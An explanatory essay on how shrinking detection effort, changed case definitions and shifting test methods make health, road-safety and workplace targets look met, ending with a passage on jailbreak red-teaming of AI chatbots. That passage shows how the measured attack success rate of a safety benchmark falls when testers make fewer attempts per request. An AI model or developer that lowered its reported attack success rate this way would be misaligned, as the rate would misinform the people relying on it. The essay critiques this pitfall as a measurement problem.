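Leaving out deaths, the injury rate in police figures fell by 32% while the hospital admission rate rose by 1%. If admissions followed the true number of serious injuries, the detection fraction, meaning the share of those injuries that police recorded, must have dropped by about a third. Gill and colleagues concluded that the fall in the police figures probably reflected less complete reporting. They allowed that injuries too minor for a hospital bed might have declined, since admissions would not show this.

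Hospitals might also have begun admitting people with milder injuries, which would hide a real decline. Gill and colleagues thought it implausible that the two changes had canceled out so closely, but their figures give this explanation some support, because longer stays fell by 8% while shorter ones rose by about 13%. Even if longer stays are the better guide, police detection still fell by about a quarter.

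### The government's defense of the police figures

The Department for Transport knew that the police missed many injuries. When critics raised the problem in 2006, a spokesman replied that police figures "do provide a straight year-on-year comparison," according to BBC News' *Road casualty figures falling*. The House of Commons Transport Committee called this argument, which relies on the police recording the same share of injuries each year, the "trend defence."

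The department also warned against relying on hospital data. In *Road casualties Great Britain 2006* (2007), it pointed out that 60% of cyclists admitted to hospital had not collided with anything, compared with 5% of the injured cyclists in police records. This helps explain why the two totals differ, but not why their trends differed, because the admission rate for cyclists fell slightly between 1996 and 2004. More than half of the fall in the police figures came from people in cars, whose recorded rate dropped by 35% while their admission rate dropped by 1%.

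In its *Eleventh Report*, in 2008, the committee rejected the trend defense. By 2007, recorded serious injuries were 37% below the baseline, but deaths, which the police hardly ever miss, were only 18% below it. The police had once recorded 11 to 13 serious injuries for every death and now recorded nine. Researchers could attribute only part of this change to safer cars or different kinds of crashes. Better medical care would lower deaths, not serious injuries. Insurance claims for injuries were rising, and fire crews were attending as many collisions as before. The committee decided it could "no longer conclude that good progress is being made."

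The department's strongest reply came four years later, in *Linking Police and Hospital data on Road Accidents in England* (2012). Analysts matched individual police and hospital records from 1999 to 2009, then used a method called *capture–recapture* to estimate how many people neither source had recorded. For Great Britain in 2009, they worked with roughly these numbers:

- The police recorded 24,000 serious injuries.
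- Hospitals admitted 39,000 people.
- About 11,000 people were in both groups.

The police had therefore recorded 28% of the hospital patients as seriously injured. If they recorded the same share of all serious injuries, the 24,000 they recorded were out of a total of about 85,000.

The estimated total for England fell by 24%, from 98,200 in 1999 to 74,300 in 2009. The police count of serious injuries fell by 37%. The department concluded that the police figures were the better guide to the trend and found no strong evidence that the share known to police had changed.

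Its estimates also allow a less favorable reading. The share that police recorded fell from 33% to 28%, a relative drop of about 15%. With these numbers, the detection formula implies that about two-thirds of the recorded decline was real. Between 2002 and 2005, when police and hospital figures diverged most, the police count fell by 19% and the estimated total by only 5%.

The department reasonably suspected that hospitals had caused this apparent drop in detection. If hospitals admitted more people with minor injuries, whom police rarely hear about, the share of patients in police records would fall even if the police worked as before. Capture–recapture also assumes that being in one set of records does not make a person more likely to be in the other, but badly injured people are more likely to be in both. The department called its results illustrative.

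The government met the target a year early. According to Road Safety GB's *DfT stats show casualties down in 2009*, deaths and serious injuries together were 44% below the baseline in 2009. Deaths alone were down 38%, even though traffic had grown by 15%, so much of the progress was clearly real by then. The police figures were most misleading in 2006, when the combined count was down 33% but deaths were down only 11%.

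### When police stopped judging severity themselves

In July 2009 the UK Statistics Authority, which checks official figures, told the department to publish an estimate of under-reporting. Otherwise, according to Straight Statistics' *Why road casualties don't add up*, it would have to rename the series "Police recorded road casualty statistics." *Assessment of Road Casualty Statistics* (Alldritt, 2009) confirmed the figures' official status in December, after the department had responded. The word "Reported" was also added to the annual report's title, making it *Reported Road Casualties Great Britain*.

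Officers also had to judge at the roadside whether an injury was serious. In the matched records, they labeled only 58% of hospital inpatients "serious," though the definition covered all inpatients.

From late 2015, many police forces switched to a system in which officers choose injuries from a list and software assigns the severity. A broken arm counts as serious and a sprain as slight, whatever the officer thinks. The Department for Transport's *Guide to severity adjustments for reported road casualties Great Britain* gives an early estimate that the change added 5% to 15% to the national total of serious injuries. London's Metropolitan Police recorded a marked increase, while the numbers were more stable in Durham, where staff had already been checking each case closely.

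The department now estimates what earlier counts would have been under the new system, which can change a target's baseline. National Highways, which runs England's motorways and major roads, had a target of halving deaths and serious injuries from their 2005–2009 average. Highways Magazine reports that the adjustment lowered this baseline from 3,100 to 2,999. In 2025, 1,875 people were killed or seriously injured, a reduction of 37.5% from the adjusted baseline or 39.5% from the original. Both fall short of the target.

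In January 2026, the Department for Transport's *Road Safety Strategy* set another national target for Britain, a 65% cut in deaths and serious injuries by 2035 from the 2022–2024 level. Road Safety GB's *Figures confirm fall in road deaths in 2025* (2026) reports that deaths fell by 3% in 2025, while deaths and serious injuries together rose by 4%. Several police forces changed their recording system during the baseline years or in 2025, so measured progress toward the target will depend partly on how well the department adjusts for the change.

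### Workplace injuries and the rules for recording them

American employers keep a log of injuries and illnesses under rules set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys these logs to produce national figures. The estimated number of private-sector cases fell from 6.8 million in 1992 to 4.4 million in 2003, a drop of 36%. Officials took the decline as evidence that workplaces had become safer.

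In 2007, two researchers tested whether changes in the recording rules could explain the decline in cases. They used a statistical method that estimates from the data the years when a trend changes. Cases fell by 0.5% a year from 1992 to 1994, by 3.1% a year from 1995 to 2000, and by 8.3% a year from 2001 to 2003.

Both bends in the trend came around the time of a rule change. In 1995 OSHA began collecting records by mail or electronically, and employers had less reason to expect an inspector to check their logs. In 2002 a new rule narrowed the definition of many recordable injuries. The researchers calculated that cases would have fallen by about 408,000 if the 1992–1994 trend had continued. Instead, cases fell by 2.4 million, and the researchers attributed the other 2 million, or 83% of the decline, to the rule changes.

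That percentage is much less certain than it looks, because the starting trend rests on only three years of data. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 3% a year to a rise of 2%. If cases had already been falling by 3% a year, the total would have dropped by about 2 million without any change in the rules, leaving less than a fifth of the decline to explain. The second bend also disappeared, or nearly disappeared, when the researchers used injuries per worker instead of injury counts. They preferred counts because they believed undercounting distorted the rates.

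The dates also don't match exactly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Recordkeeping changes affect the Occupational Injury and Illness data* says the new rule took effect on January 1, 2002, but the researchers placed the bend in 2001. They argued that the rule already applied to injuries from 2001 because employers report each year's cases the following spring. A recession also began in 2001, but the researchers found that too few jobs were lost in dangerous industries to explain the decline.

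Other records support their main conclusion better than the 83% does. Hospital emergency departments treated an estimated 3.3 million work injuries in 1996 and 3.4 million in 2003. An Illinois register of severe injuries showed no significant decline in severe work injuries between 1995 and 2003. Deaths at work fell nationally by only 8% between 1992 and 2003. These sources cover more serious injuries, so they can't rule out a large drop in minor ones.

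The bureau had warned in Wiatrowski's *Occupational injury and illness* (2004) that the new definitions had changed the statistics and made it hard to compare old and new data. Officials still treated falling counts as proof of success. When the 2007 figures came out, OSHA's head, Edwin Foulke, said that employees were "safer in the workplace than ever before," according to ISHN's *Chao and Foulke issue statements on 2007 workplace injury and illness rates*.

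More recent figures from Türkiye show how many injuries an official count can miss. *Asymmetric impact of the 2012 Occupational Health and Safety Law* analyzed 18 years of national records. The rate of recorded work injuries fell from 948 per 100,000 in 2007 to 627 in 2012, a 34% drop that would have met many safety targets. After a new safety law in 2012, the recorded rate rose to 2,864 by 2019 and 4,316 by 2024. Work is unlikely to have become more than four times as dangerous in seven years, so most of the increase probably came from employers reporting injuries they had previously left out. The earlier decline is therefore weak evidence that work became safer.

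### Hospitals that look harder for blood clots

Surgery can cause blood clots in the legs or lungs. Many US hospitals publish the share of patients who develop one, and by 2013 the government was preparing to tie payments to such measures. Doctors usually confirm a clot with a scan, so a hospital that scans more patients may find more clots and appear to provide worse care.

Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, tested this with insurance claims for 954,926 Medicare patients who had one of 11 major operations at 2,786 hospitals in 2009 or 2010. They divided the hospitals into four groups by how often each scanned for clots and adjusted the results for differences in patients' risk.

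| | Hospitals that scanned least | Hospitals that scanned most |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 |
| Recorded clots per 1,000 patients | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The hospitals in the top group scanned about five times as often as those in the bottom group and recorded almost three times as many clots. As with Lyme disease reports in Connecticut, extra searching brought diminishing returns, with one recorded clot for about every 6 scans in the bottom group and one for every 12 in the top group.

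Hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality also looked worse. They gave preventive treatment to 95.5% of patients, compared with 93.3% at the lowest-rated hospitals, but recorded 6.4 clots per 1,000 patients, compared with 4.8. Someone choosing a hospital by its clot rate would have tended to avoid them.

The comparison does not prove that scanning caused the whole difference. Some hospitals may have scanned more because their patients really had more clots, and insurance claims describe a patient's condition only roughly. Critics questioned the risk adjustment, so Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014) re-examined the question with clinical data in *Association between Hospital Imaging Use and Venous Thromboembolism Events Rates*. Chung, Ju and colleagues (2015) noted in *Postoperative Venous Thromboembolism Outcomes Measure* that several studies had found disproportionately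 high clot rates at hospitals that scanned more.

If scanning explains most of the gap, a hospital could move from the top group to the bottom one and cut its recorded clot rate by 63% without preventing any clots. Doctors would leave some dangerous clots untreated, and those patients would be worse off. Other patients might benefit from avoiding blood thinners, which carry a risk of bleeding, for small clots that would never have caused harm.

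### When fewer positive tests make a count more accurate

*Clostridioides difficile*, or *C. difficile*, is a bacterium that causes severe diarrhea, often in hospital patients who have taken antibiotics. It makes people sick by releasing toxins, but some people carry it without getting sick. A genetic test detects bacteria able to make the toxins, while a toxin test looks for the toxins themselves. A hospital's infection count therefore depends on which test its laboratory uses.

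Polage, Gyorke and colleagues (2015), in *Overdiagnosis of Clostridium difficile Infection in the Molecular Test Era*, used both tests on 1,416 patients at a California hospital. The genetic test was positive for 293, but 162 of these had no detectable toxin. Doctors saw only the toxin results, so most of the 162 went without treatment. None of the 162 developed a complication from the infection, compared with 10 of the other 131, who did have toxin.

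If a hospital that relied on the genetic test had switched to the toxin test, its count for these patients would have fallen by 55%. The lower number would have been more accurate, and fewer people would have taken antibiotics they did not need. The best defense of testing less is that some tests mainly find people who aren't ill. However, the toxin test missed an infection that contributed to the death of one of the 162 patients, and the study covered only one hospital.

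The same defense would be weaker for a hospital that simply told doctors to order fewer tests. The hospital would need to show that its untested patients did as well as the 162 in California.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Two well-known principles predict that people will distort a number once something important depends on it. The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated one in his 1976 paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor."

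One of Campbell's examples was a crackdown on crime under President Nixon. He thought it mainly affected the statistics, because police left some crimes unrecorded and moved others into less serious categories.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." He was describing the relationship between interest rates and the amount of money in the economy, which had seemed steady until officials tried to use it to control the money supply. His claim was narrower than the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in 1997.

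The regularity in Goodhart's principle is, for a health or safety target, the link between recorded cases and real ones. His version does not require anyone to lie, since people may just respond to the number they are judged by. Campbell's phrase "corruption pressures" suggests something closer to dishonesty. Both principles assume that pressure causes the distortion.

The road figures don't fit that assumption well. The target belonged to the Department for Transport, but police officers recorded the figures and had little to gain from a lower count. Steve Green, a chief constable, told the Transport Select Committee that there was "no organised conspiracy to under-record" and no incentive for one, because the Home Office gave road safety so little priority.

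The matched records support the police chief's claim, which he might be expected to make in any case. If officers had been downgrading injuries to help meet the target, the share of hospital inpatients they labeled "serious" should have dropped sharply, but it fell only marginally between 1999 and 2009. The records can't show whether officers left out some crashes.

Pressure may still have affected how officials treated the figures. The department had more reason to question a count that showed it falling behind than one that showed it on track. In 2008 its representatives told the committee that they were "very happy" with the police data, and they could have been sincere but mistaken.

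### Four routes to a lower detection fraction

The share of cases that are recorded can fall because someone improves the method, money or staff run short, people become less vigilant after a success, or someone deliberately avoids looking.

The evidence is strongest for changes in method. In the California hospital, researchers ran both tests on the same patients, so only the change of test could explain the difference. A change in the wording of laboratory results probably explains the fall in Massachusetts's Lyme count. OSHA's narrower rules also changed the method, but whether they improved it is debatable, and their effect could be anywhere from modest to very large.

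It is clear how budget and staff cuts could lower recorded counts, but the effect has been measured less. Police witnesses told the committee that officers mostly reported the crashes they attended, so a smaller roads police force had reported fewer. The witnesses knew the work well, but they did not show how far reporting had fallen as officers left. FoodNet's surveillance was cut too recently for the effect on food poisoning counts to be known.

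Leprosy provides the main evidence that attention relaxes after a success, but funding also fell, and the two causes are hard to separate. After the government met a separate target for road casualties in poor districts in 2005, one expert warned the committee that officials might now overlook the problem there, though poor children were still far more likely to die as pedestrians.

Under-recording is sometimes deliberate. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which investigates government programs for the US Congress, listed intentional under-recording among the main reasons for incomplete injury logs. Some employers did it in response to OSHA's inspection policies or to win safety competitions. In hospitals and workplaces, unlike on the roads, the organization being judged often records the cases itself.

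Rewards for low injury rates can pass that pressure on to workers. If one reported injury costs a whole team its bonus, a worker with a sprained wrist may keep quiet for the sake of colleagues. The same agency, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, examined these schemes in a 2012 report, *Workplace Safety and Health*. It estimated from a national survey that 22% of manufacturers rewarded workers for low rates of reported injuries and 56% tested workers for drugs or alcohol after an incident. Experts told the agency that both practices could discourage reporting.

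But the agency found little research on whether they did. A bonus might also make people work more carefully, and either response would lower the recorded rate. The 2012 report therefore shows that many companies gave workers a reason to hide injuries, but it doesn't show how many workers hid them. India's order to stop searching for leprosy patients was certainly deliberate, but we similarly can't tell from it whether officials meant to lower the count or to move leprosy care into ordinary clinics.

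## How can a target be protected from changes in measurement?

A safeguard against a fall in the share of cases that are detected can work even if nobody knows whether the fall was deliberate. The most direct safeguard is to keep the amount of searching for cases constant.

### Surveys with constant effort

The United States sets targets for lead in the blood because even low levels can affect children's learning. Doctors test many children for lead, but the national targets don't use those results. CDC's *Data and Statistics* explains that doctors usually test people at high risk and that each state has its own testing and reporting rules. The number of state and local health departments sending results to CDC also varied, ranging from 36 to 44 between 2002 and 2010.

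The targets instead use the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which CDC calls the best source for national estimates of how many children have elevated lead levels. *Supporting Statement B* (2025), a planning document from the National Center for Health Statistics, describes five mobile teams that examine a random sample of about 5,000 people a year at 20 sites. If the teams examined half as many people, their estimates would be less precise but no more likely to be too low than too high, whereas a count of cases found in clinics would tend to fall if clinics tested half as many children.

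CDC's *Healthy People Objectives* reports that the United States met its 2020 blood lead targets for children aged 1 to 5. The average level fell from 1.8 to 0.8 micrograms per deciliter, or 55%. The 97.5th percentile, the level that only 2.5% of children exceed, fell from 5.8 to 3.5, or 40%. A drop in the number of tests doctors ordered could not have caused these declines.

The 2030 target is harder to judge. The Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion, which runs the federal health targets, wants the 97.5th percentile to fall from 3.31 to 1.18 (*Reduce blood lead levels in children aged 1 to 5 years*). EDF, an environmental group, says the survey tests about 1,000 children aged 1 to 5 every two years. Only about 25 of them would be above the 97.5th percentile, so a few unusual results can move it.

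ODPHP's *Reduce exposure to lead* shows how uncertain such figures can be. Among children aged 1 to 5, the 95th percentile lead level fell 38%, from 2.76 in 2015–16 to 1.72 in 2021–23. But the confidence interval for the later figure runs from 1.00 to 4.21, so the level might have risen. The estimate for everyone aged one and over is much more precise. It fell from 2.75 to 2.02, with a confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.21 for the later figure, against a target of 1.74.

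Surveys are even worse at detecting changes in rare events. If 476,000 Americans a year are diagnosed with Lyme disease, a random sample of 5,000 people would include about seven of them. A 25% reduction would leave about five, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

People can also refuse to take part. In 2017–18, 48.8% of eligible people completed the examination, according to ODPHP's *National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES)*. If families in old houses with lead paint became less willing to participate, measured lead levels could fall. Statisticians adjust for people who don't respond, but can only correct for differences they know about.

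A survey also needs steady funding. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) reports that the center that runs NHANES had a budget of $187.4 million for all its work in the 2025 fiscal year, and that its purchasing power had fallen by 16% since 2009. Axios' *HHS recalls laid-off health statistics staff* (2025) reports that in October 2025 HHS sent layoff notices to all eight civilian employees who planned the survey, then withdrew them within days. The pandemic had already cut short the 2019–20 round. An unfinished survey is easier to notice than a clinic that has stopped testing, because it leaves an obvious gap in the record rather than a lower count.

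### Tests and positivity beside the cases

Few programs can afford a national examination survey. A cheaper safeguard is to publish the number of tests and the share that are positive alongside the number of cases, as the White House's reopening criteria partly did. This works best when the same kinds of people get tested each year.

UKHSA's HIV figures show how much positivity depends on where testing takes place.

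| Where people in England took HIV tests | Number tested | Share positive |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments, 24 sites, April 2022 to December 2024 | 1,377,299 | 0.05% |
| Sexual health services, 2024 | 1,318,795 | 0.1% |
| General practices in the monitoring system, 2024 | 176,968 | 0.3% |
| Clinics testing partners of people with HIV, 2024 | 830 | 5% |

Publishing HIV test positivity separately for each setting would prevent a change in where people are tested from being mistaken for a change in how common HIV is. If sexual health services test a million people and 0.1% are positive, they find 1,000 infections. If emergency departments then test another million and 0.05% are positive, they find 500 more. Recorded cases rise by 50% and overall positivity falls by a quarter, to 0.075%, even though HIV is just as common as before and neither setting's rate has changed.

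The agency also has to say which positive results it counts. The emergency departments in the table found 8,624 people with HIV, but most of them already knew they had it and were receiving care. Only 719 were new diagnoses. Counting all 8,624 instead of only the new diagnoses would raise positivity from 0.05% to 0.63%.

Van Gordon and colleagues concluded that dividing COVID-19 cases by tests solved only some of the problems with case counts. Their method detected more changes in the epidemic in countries that let anyone take a test, and this policy mattered more than the number of tests. They also found that low- and middle-income countries had enough tests to measure prevalence precisely if they tested people at random.

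### How ill patients are at diagnosis

When the search for cases weakens, patients wait longer for a diagnosis and are often sicker when they get one. In India, the share of new leprosy patients with visible disability rose after health workers stopped searching from house to house.

UKHSA classifies an HIV diagnosis as late based on the patient's count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. The count must be below 350 per cubic millimeter of blood within 91 days of diagnosis, and there must be no evidence of recent infection, such as a negative HIV test in the previous 24 months. The second condition matters because CD4 counts can drop temporarily soon after infection.

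England's figure of 42% late diagnoses in 2024 covers only 2,196 of the 2,656 adults UKHSA counts as newly diagnosed. The records of the rest, about one in six, probably lacked the information needed to classify them. Among Black African heterosexual men, 57% of diagnoses were late, which suggests that testing reaches these men especially late and that their diagnoses are therefore a particularly poor guide to recent infections.

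As with leprosy, the share of late diagnoses can rise because fewer people are catching the disease. Suppose a country diagnoses 400 people late and 600 early. If prevention halves the early diagnoses to 300 while doctors still find 400 people who were infected long ago, the late share rises from 40% to 57%, even though doctors are searching as thoroughly as before. A target based on the number of late diagnoses would avoid this error because that number stays at 400.

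A new testing program can raise both the number of late diagnoses and their share of all diagnoses by uncovering old infections, as testing in England's emergency departments did. A rise in late diagnoses is therefore a sign of weaker searching for infections only if testing has not expanded. The rise can also come too late to serve as a warning. If a government cut testing a few months before its deadline, late diagnoses would at first fall along with all the others, and the missed patients would be diagnosed only after the government had announced its success.

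### Deaths and other outcomes that are hard to miss

A death is much harder to overlook than an infection or a minor injury, so British members of Parliament compared road deaths with police counts of serious injuries. England's HIV plan also includes a target to cut AIDS-related deaths by 90% between 2010 and 2030.

These deaths fell from 267 in 2010 to an estimated 90 in 2024, according to UKHSA. A steady decline toward the target of 27 would have reached 99 by then, so England was ahead of schedule on deaths but far behind on new diagnoses. Deaths are a good check on whether patients receive treatment in time, but because modern drugs keep people with HIV alive, deaths can fall even when just as many people are catching the virus.

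Deaths also respond slowly to changes in new infections. Untreated HIV usually takes about a decade to cause AIDS, so deaths in 2030 will partly reflect infections from around 2020.

The cause of death can also be hard to establish. UKHSA knew of 643 deaths among people with HIV in 2024, but had a recorded cause for only 412. Of these, 94 were HIV-related or possibly so. Applying that share to all 643 gives about 150 deaths, compared with the 90 that UKHSA classified as AIDS-related. The agency began collecting more detailed information on causes in 2019, so the 2010 baseline is less reliable than recent figures.

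Small numbers also vary by chance. If England averaged 27 AIDS-related deaths a year, the total in most years would fall anywhere from about 17 to 38. An average over several years would be a fairer test of the target, but it would delay the result.

### Two overlapping lists

An agency can estimate how many cases it missed by comparing two separate lists. Suppose a hospital lists 200 people with a disease, a laboratory lists 150, and 60 people are on both. The laboratory found 60 of the hospital's 200 patients, or 30%. If it also found 30% of everyone with the disease, its 150 patients are 30% of the total:

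estimated total = 200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500

The lists contain 290 different people, counting the 60 on both only once. An estimated 210 more are on neither list, which brings the total to 500. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance gives that total a range of roughly 420 to 580. Comparing two such estimates could reveal a 30% reduction but not reliably a 10% one.

This method is called capture–recapture, and Britain's Department for Transport used it to estimate serious road injuries. As with those injuries, severe cases of a disease are often more likely to be on both lists, which breaks the method's main assumption. The next table shows the effect when 500 people are ill and each list is more likely to include severe cases.

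| | People who are ill | Hospital list | Laboratory list | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 100 | 80 | 70 | 56 |
| Mild cases | 400 | 120 | 80 | 24 |
| Total | 500 | 200 | 150 | 80 |

The formula now gives 200 × 150 ÷ 80 = 375, which is 125 too few. The laboratory found 40% of the hospital's patients but only 30% of everyone who was ill, because the hospital's patients included so many of the severe cases. The formula applies the 40% to everyone, which makes the estimate too low.

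Calculating severe and mild cases separately would give the right answer, 100 plus 400. But the agency would have to know that severity was the problem and have recorded it for each patient.

If the estimate is 25% too low in both the first and last years, a percentage target is unaffected. A change in the overlap between the two lists is a bigger problem. In the original example, suppose the laboratory starts giving priority to samples from the hospital, so that the overlap rises from 60 to 86 while both lists stay the same length. The estimated total would fall from 500 to 349, a 30% reduction, even if the actual number of cases had not changed.

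Missed matches between the lists have the opposite effect. If clerks recognize only 50 of the 60 people on both lists, the estimate rises to 600. Better matching in a later year would lower the estimate to 500, which would look like progress.

### Models that work back from diagnoses

UKHSA estimates HIV infections among gay and bisexual men with a model that combines the number of diagnoses with patients' CD4 counts. These counts fall gradually without treatment, so a low count suggests that the patient caught HIV years ago. The model uses assumed rates of decline to estimate when diagnosed men were infected and how many infected men remain undiagnosed. If a testing program finds old infections, the model should therefore add most of them to earlier years, not the current one.

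Using this method, UKHSA estimates that new infections fell from 1,010 in 2015 to 500 in 2019 and were about 480 in 2024. The plausible range is 450 to 570 for 2019 but 300 to 750 for 2024, because many men who caught HIV recently have not been diagnosed yet. Infections in 2024 could therefore have been anywhere from 40% below to 50% above the central estimate for 2019. The estimate is least certain for the most recent year, which is usually the year used to judge whether a government has met its target.

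The 2026 estimates were about half those in the previous report because UKHSA's new model allows for migration, whereas the old one treated men with undiagnosed HIV as a closed group. The trend stayed similar, so a target for a percentage reduction would have been largely unaffected if UKHSA also recalculated the baseline. But a target of fewer than 600 infections a year could have gone from missed to met because of the model change alone.

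In 2022, laboratories in Massachusetts found two cases of gonorrhea with reduced sensitivity to ceftriaxone, the last recommended antibiotic. There could easily have been others, because even after the state asked doctors for more samples, it received suitable ones for resistance testing from only 5.5% of gonorrhea cases. Oliveira Roster, Rönn and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the undetected burden and the likelihood of strain persistence*, used a model to interpret the count of two.

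The researchers simulated the arrival of such a strain and kept the runs that matched a given pattern of detections. When laboratories found the first case, there were on average 5.4 undetected infections (range 0 to 18), and the strain was still spreading in 66% of the simulations. After 180 days without another detected case, it was still spreading in 2%.

Confidence that the strain has disappeared depends on how often treatment fails, because the model assumes that doctors test for resistance when it does. The main version assumes that treatment fails in 80% of infections. After 30 days without another case, the strain had disappeared in 62% of simulations if treatment failed 90% of the time, but in only 47% if it failed 30%. Two patients are too few to establish the true failure rate, and both recovered after treatment that included ceftriaxone.

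The testing rates in the model must also be realistic. When the researchers doubled the modeled rate of screening among people without symptoms, the estimated number of undetected infections at the first detection fell from 5.1 to 4.3. If clinics cut screening and modelers kept using the old rate, the modelers would put too much trust in a period without detected cases.

### Counting under the old and new rules

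When an agency has good reason to change its case definition or test, it can protect a target by counting cases under both the old and new versions for a year. The difference between the two counts shows how much the change in measurement affects the total.

Suppose the baseline is 500 cases under the old rule. In the changeover year, the agency counts cases under both rules and finds 400 under the old one and 600 under the new one. Because the new rule gives 1.5 times as many cases, the agency can restate the baseline as 750. Cases have fallen by 20% under either rule. If the agency had used only the new rule that year, it would have compared 600 with 500 and reported a 20% rise.

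England's HIV target shows how hard it is to correct a baseline afterward. To exclude people already diagnosed abroad from the 2010 figure, UKHSA applied their average share from 2015–2019. Its adjusted results imply a baseline of about 4,400 instead of 5,321. A 90% cut from that baseline would allow roughly 440 diagnoses in 2030 instead of the official 532. The adjustment is accurate only if the share was similar in 2010, and the old records are too incomplete to test that properly.

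A double count also has limits. The ratio between the two counts can differ from place to place and change over time, especially if mild cases become more or less common relative to severe ones. A single national ratio for Lyme disease would probably have been wrong for both Massachusetts, where the new definition raised the count steeply, and New Hampshire, where the count fell. The old rule may also be too much work to keep using, which was why several states had abandoned it.

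### How to write a target

Officials should choose their safeguards before they know the result. When they write the target, they should specify the exact indicator and either fix the amount of testing and surveillance or require it to be reported. They should also set a minimum amount below which nobody can claim success, and state what will happen if the method changes.

Take an invented county that wants 30% fewer infections with campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning. In 2026 its laboratories tested 20,000 stool samples and confirmed 1,000 infections. The county could simply promise to "cut campylobacter by 30% by 2031," but a safer version would be:

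> In 2031, laboratories will confirm no more than 700 campylobacter infections among county residents, down from 1,000 in 2026. Each year, the county will publish the number of tests and the share that were positive, separately for clinics and hospitals. It will not claim success if either clinics or hospitals test fewer than 95% of the number of samples they tested in 2026. If laboratories adopt a new test, they will run the old and new tests on the same samples for one year, and the county will restate the baseline.

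The detection formula can help the county choose the minimum. If testing and detection both fell by 5%, the most a 95% minimum allows, a true reduction of 26% would be enough to make a 30% target look met. With an 80% minimum, a true reduction of only 12.5% could be enough. The stricter minimum costs more because the county has to keep paying for tests as the disease becomes rarer.

The next table applies the target to three possible results. It assumes that testing changes by the same percentage in clinics and hospitals.

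| Test used in 2031 | Samples tested | Confirmed infections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2026 | 20,400 | 690 | Met |
| Same as in 2026 | 15,000 | 690 | Cannot be judged |
| New test that finds 40% more infections | 20,000 | 900 | Met, because the restated baseline is 1,400 and the limit is 980 |

In the second case, infections may still have fallen, but the county would need other evidence to show this, such as a similar drop in hospital admissions for campylobacter.

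The county could still get around the minimum by testing people who are unlikely to be infected. If clinics stopped testing 4,000 patients with diarrhea and tested 4,000 healthy restaurant workers instead, the number of samples would stay the same while the number of confirmed infections fell. Polio programs make this harder by requiring health workers to find a minimum number of paralyzed children as well as carry out tests. The county has no comparable background rate of illness on which to base such a requirement, so it should count only samples from patients with symptoms toward the minimum.

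## Can an AI model pass a safety benchmark because it was tested less?

Developers test the safety of AI chatbots by asking them for things they should refuse, and the score depends partly on how hard the testers try. The requests usually come from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks. The most common score is the *attack success rate*, the share of requests for which a tester gets the model to produce something it should refuse, such as help with a crime. A developer can promise to lower this rate, much as the county promised to lower its campylobacter count.

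The *attempt budget*, the number of tries a tester is allowed for each request, affects the rate much as the number of tests affects a count of infections. The *scoring rule*, which a human or machine judge uses to decide whether an output counts as harmful, corresponds to a case definition.

### Ten attempts or one

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same request can bring a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. If the chance of a harmful answer in one attempt is *p*, the chance of a safe one is 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent, the chance of *k* safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*, and therefore:

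chance of at least one harmful answer in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to each request in a benchmark 0.8% of the time. In January the developer makes ten attempts at each request, counts a request as a failure if any answer is harmful, and reports an attack success rate of 7.7%. In June the developer tests the same model with one attempt at each request and reports 0.8%. The reported rate has fallen by 90% because the developer made fewer attempts.

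| Chance of a harmful answer per attempt | Rate with one attempt | Rate with ten attempts | Rate with 100 attempts | Apparent reduction from ten attempts to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 90% |
| 0.8% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 55% | 90% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 50% |

When harmful answers are rare, the measured rate rises almost in proportion to the number of attempts. Reducing the attempts from ten to seven would cut the January rate by 29%, enough to meet a 25% reduction target.

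A tester can have good reasons for making only one attempt. Ten attempts take about ten times as much computing, and the one-attempt rate is the right figure for a user who asks once. The ten-attempt rate is more relevant to someone who keeps trying. Either rate is a fair measure, but it is unfair to compare a one-attempt rate with a ten-attempt rate.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to a small version of Llama 2, an older model from Meta. With one answer per request, three automated judges all gave an attack success rate of zero. The researchers then asked for 100 answers to each request without changing its wording, and the judge with the most detailed scoring rule found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. If every request were equally likely to get a harmful answer, a chance of about 0.7% per answer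 would explain both results. The 50% is a rough figure because the experiment was small and nobody had checked the judge's accuracy in this setting.

### When attempts or requests differ

The formula assumes that one attempt doesn't affect the next. If a developer sets a model to give the same answer every time, ten attempts reveal no more than one. A tester who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) mentions a preliminary study in which the effectiveness of test prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of revision.

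The formula also assumes that every request is equally likely to produce a harmful answer. The next table shows three sets of 1,000 requests, each with an average chance of a harmful answer of 0.8%.

| Chance of a harmful answer | Rate with one attempt | Rate with ten attempts | Apparent reduction from ten attempts to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% for every request | 0.8% | 7.7% | 90% |
| 8% for 100 requests, zero for the rest | 0.8% | 5.7% | 86% |
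| 100% for 8 requests, zero for the rest | 0.8% | 0.8% | none |

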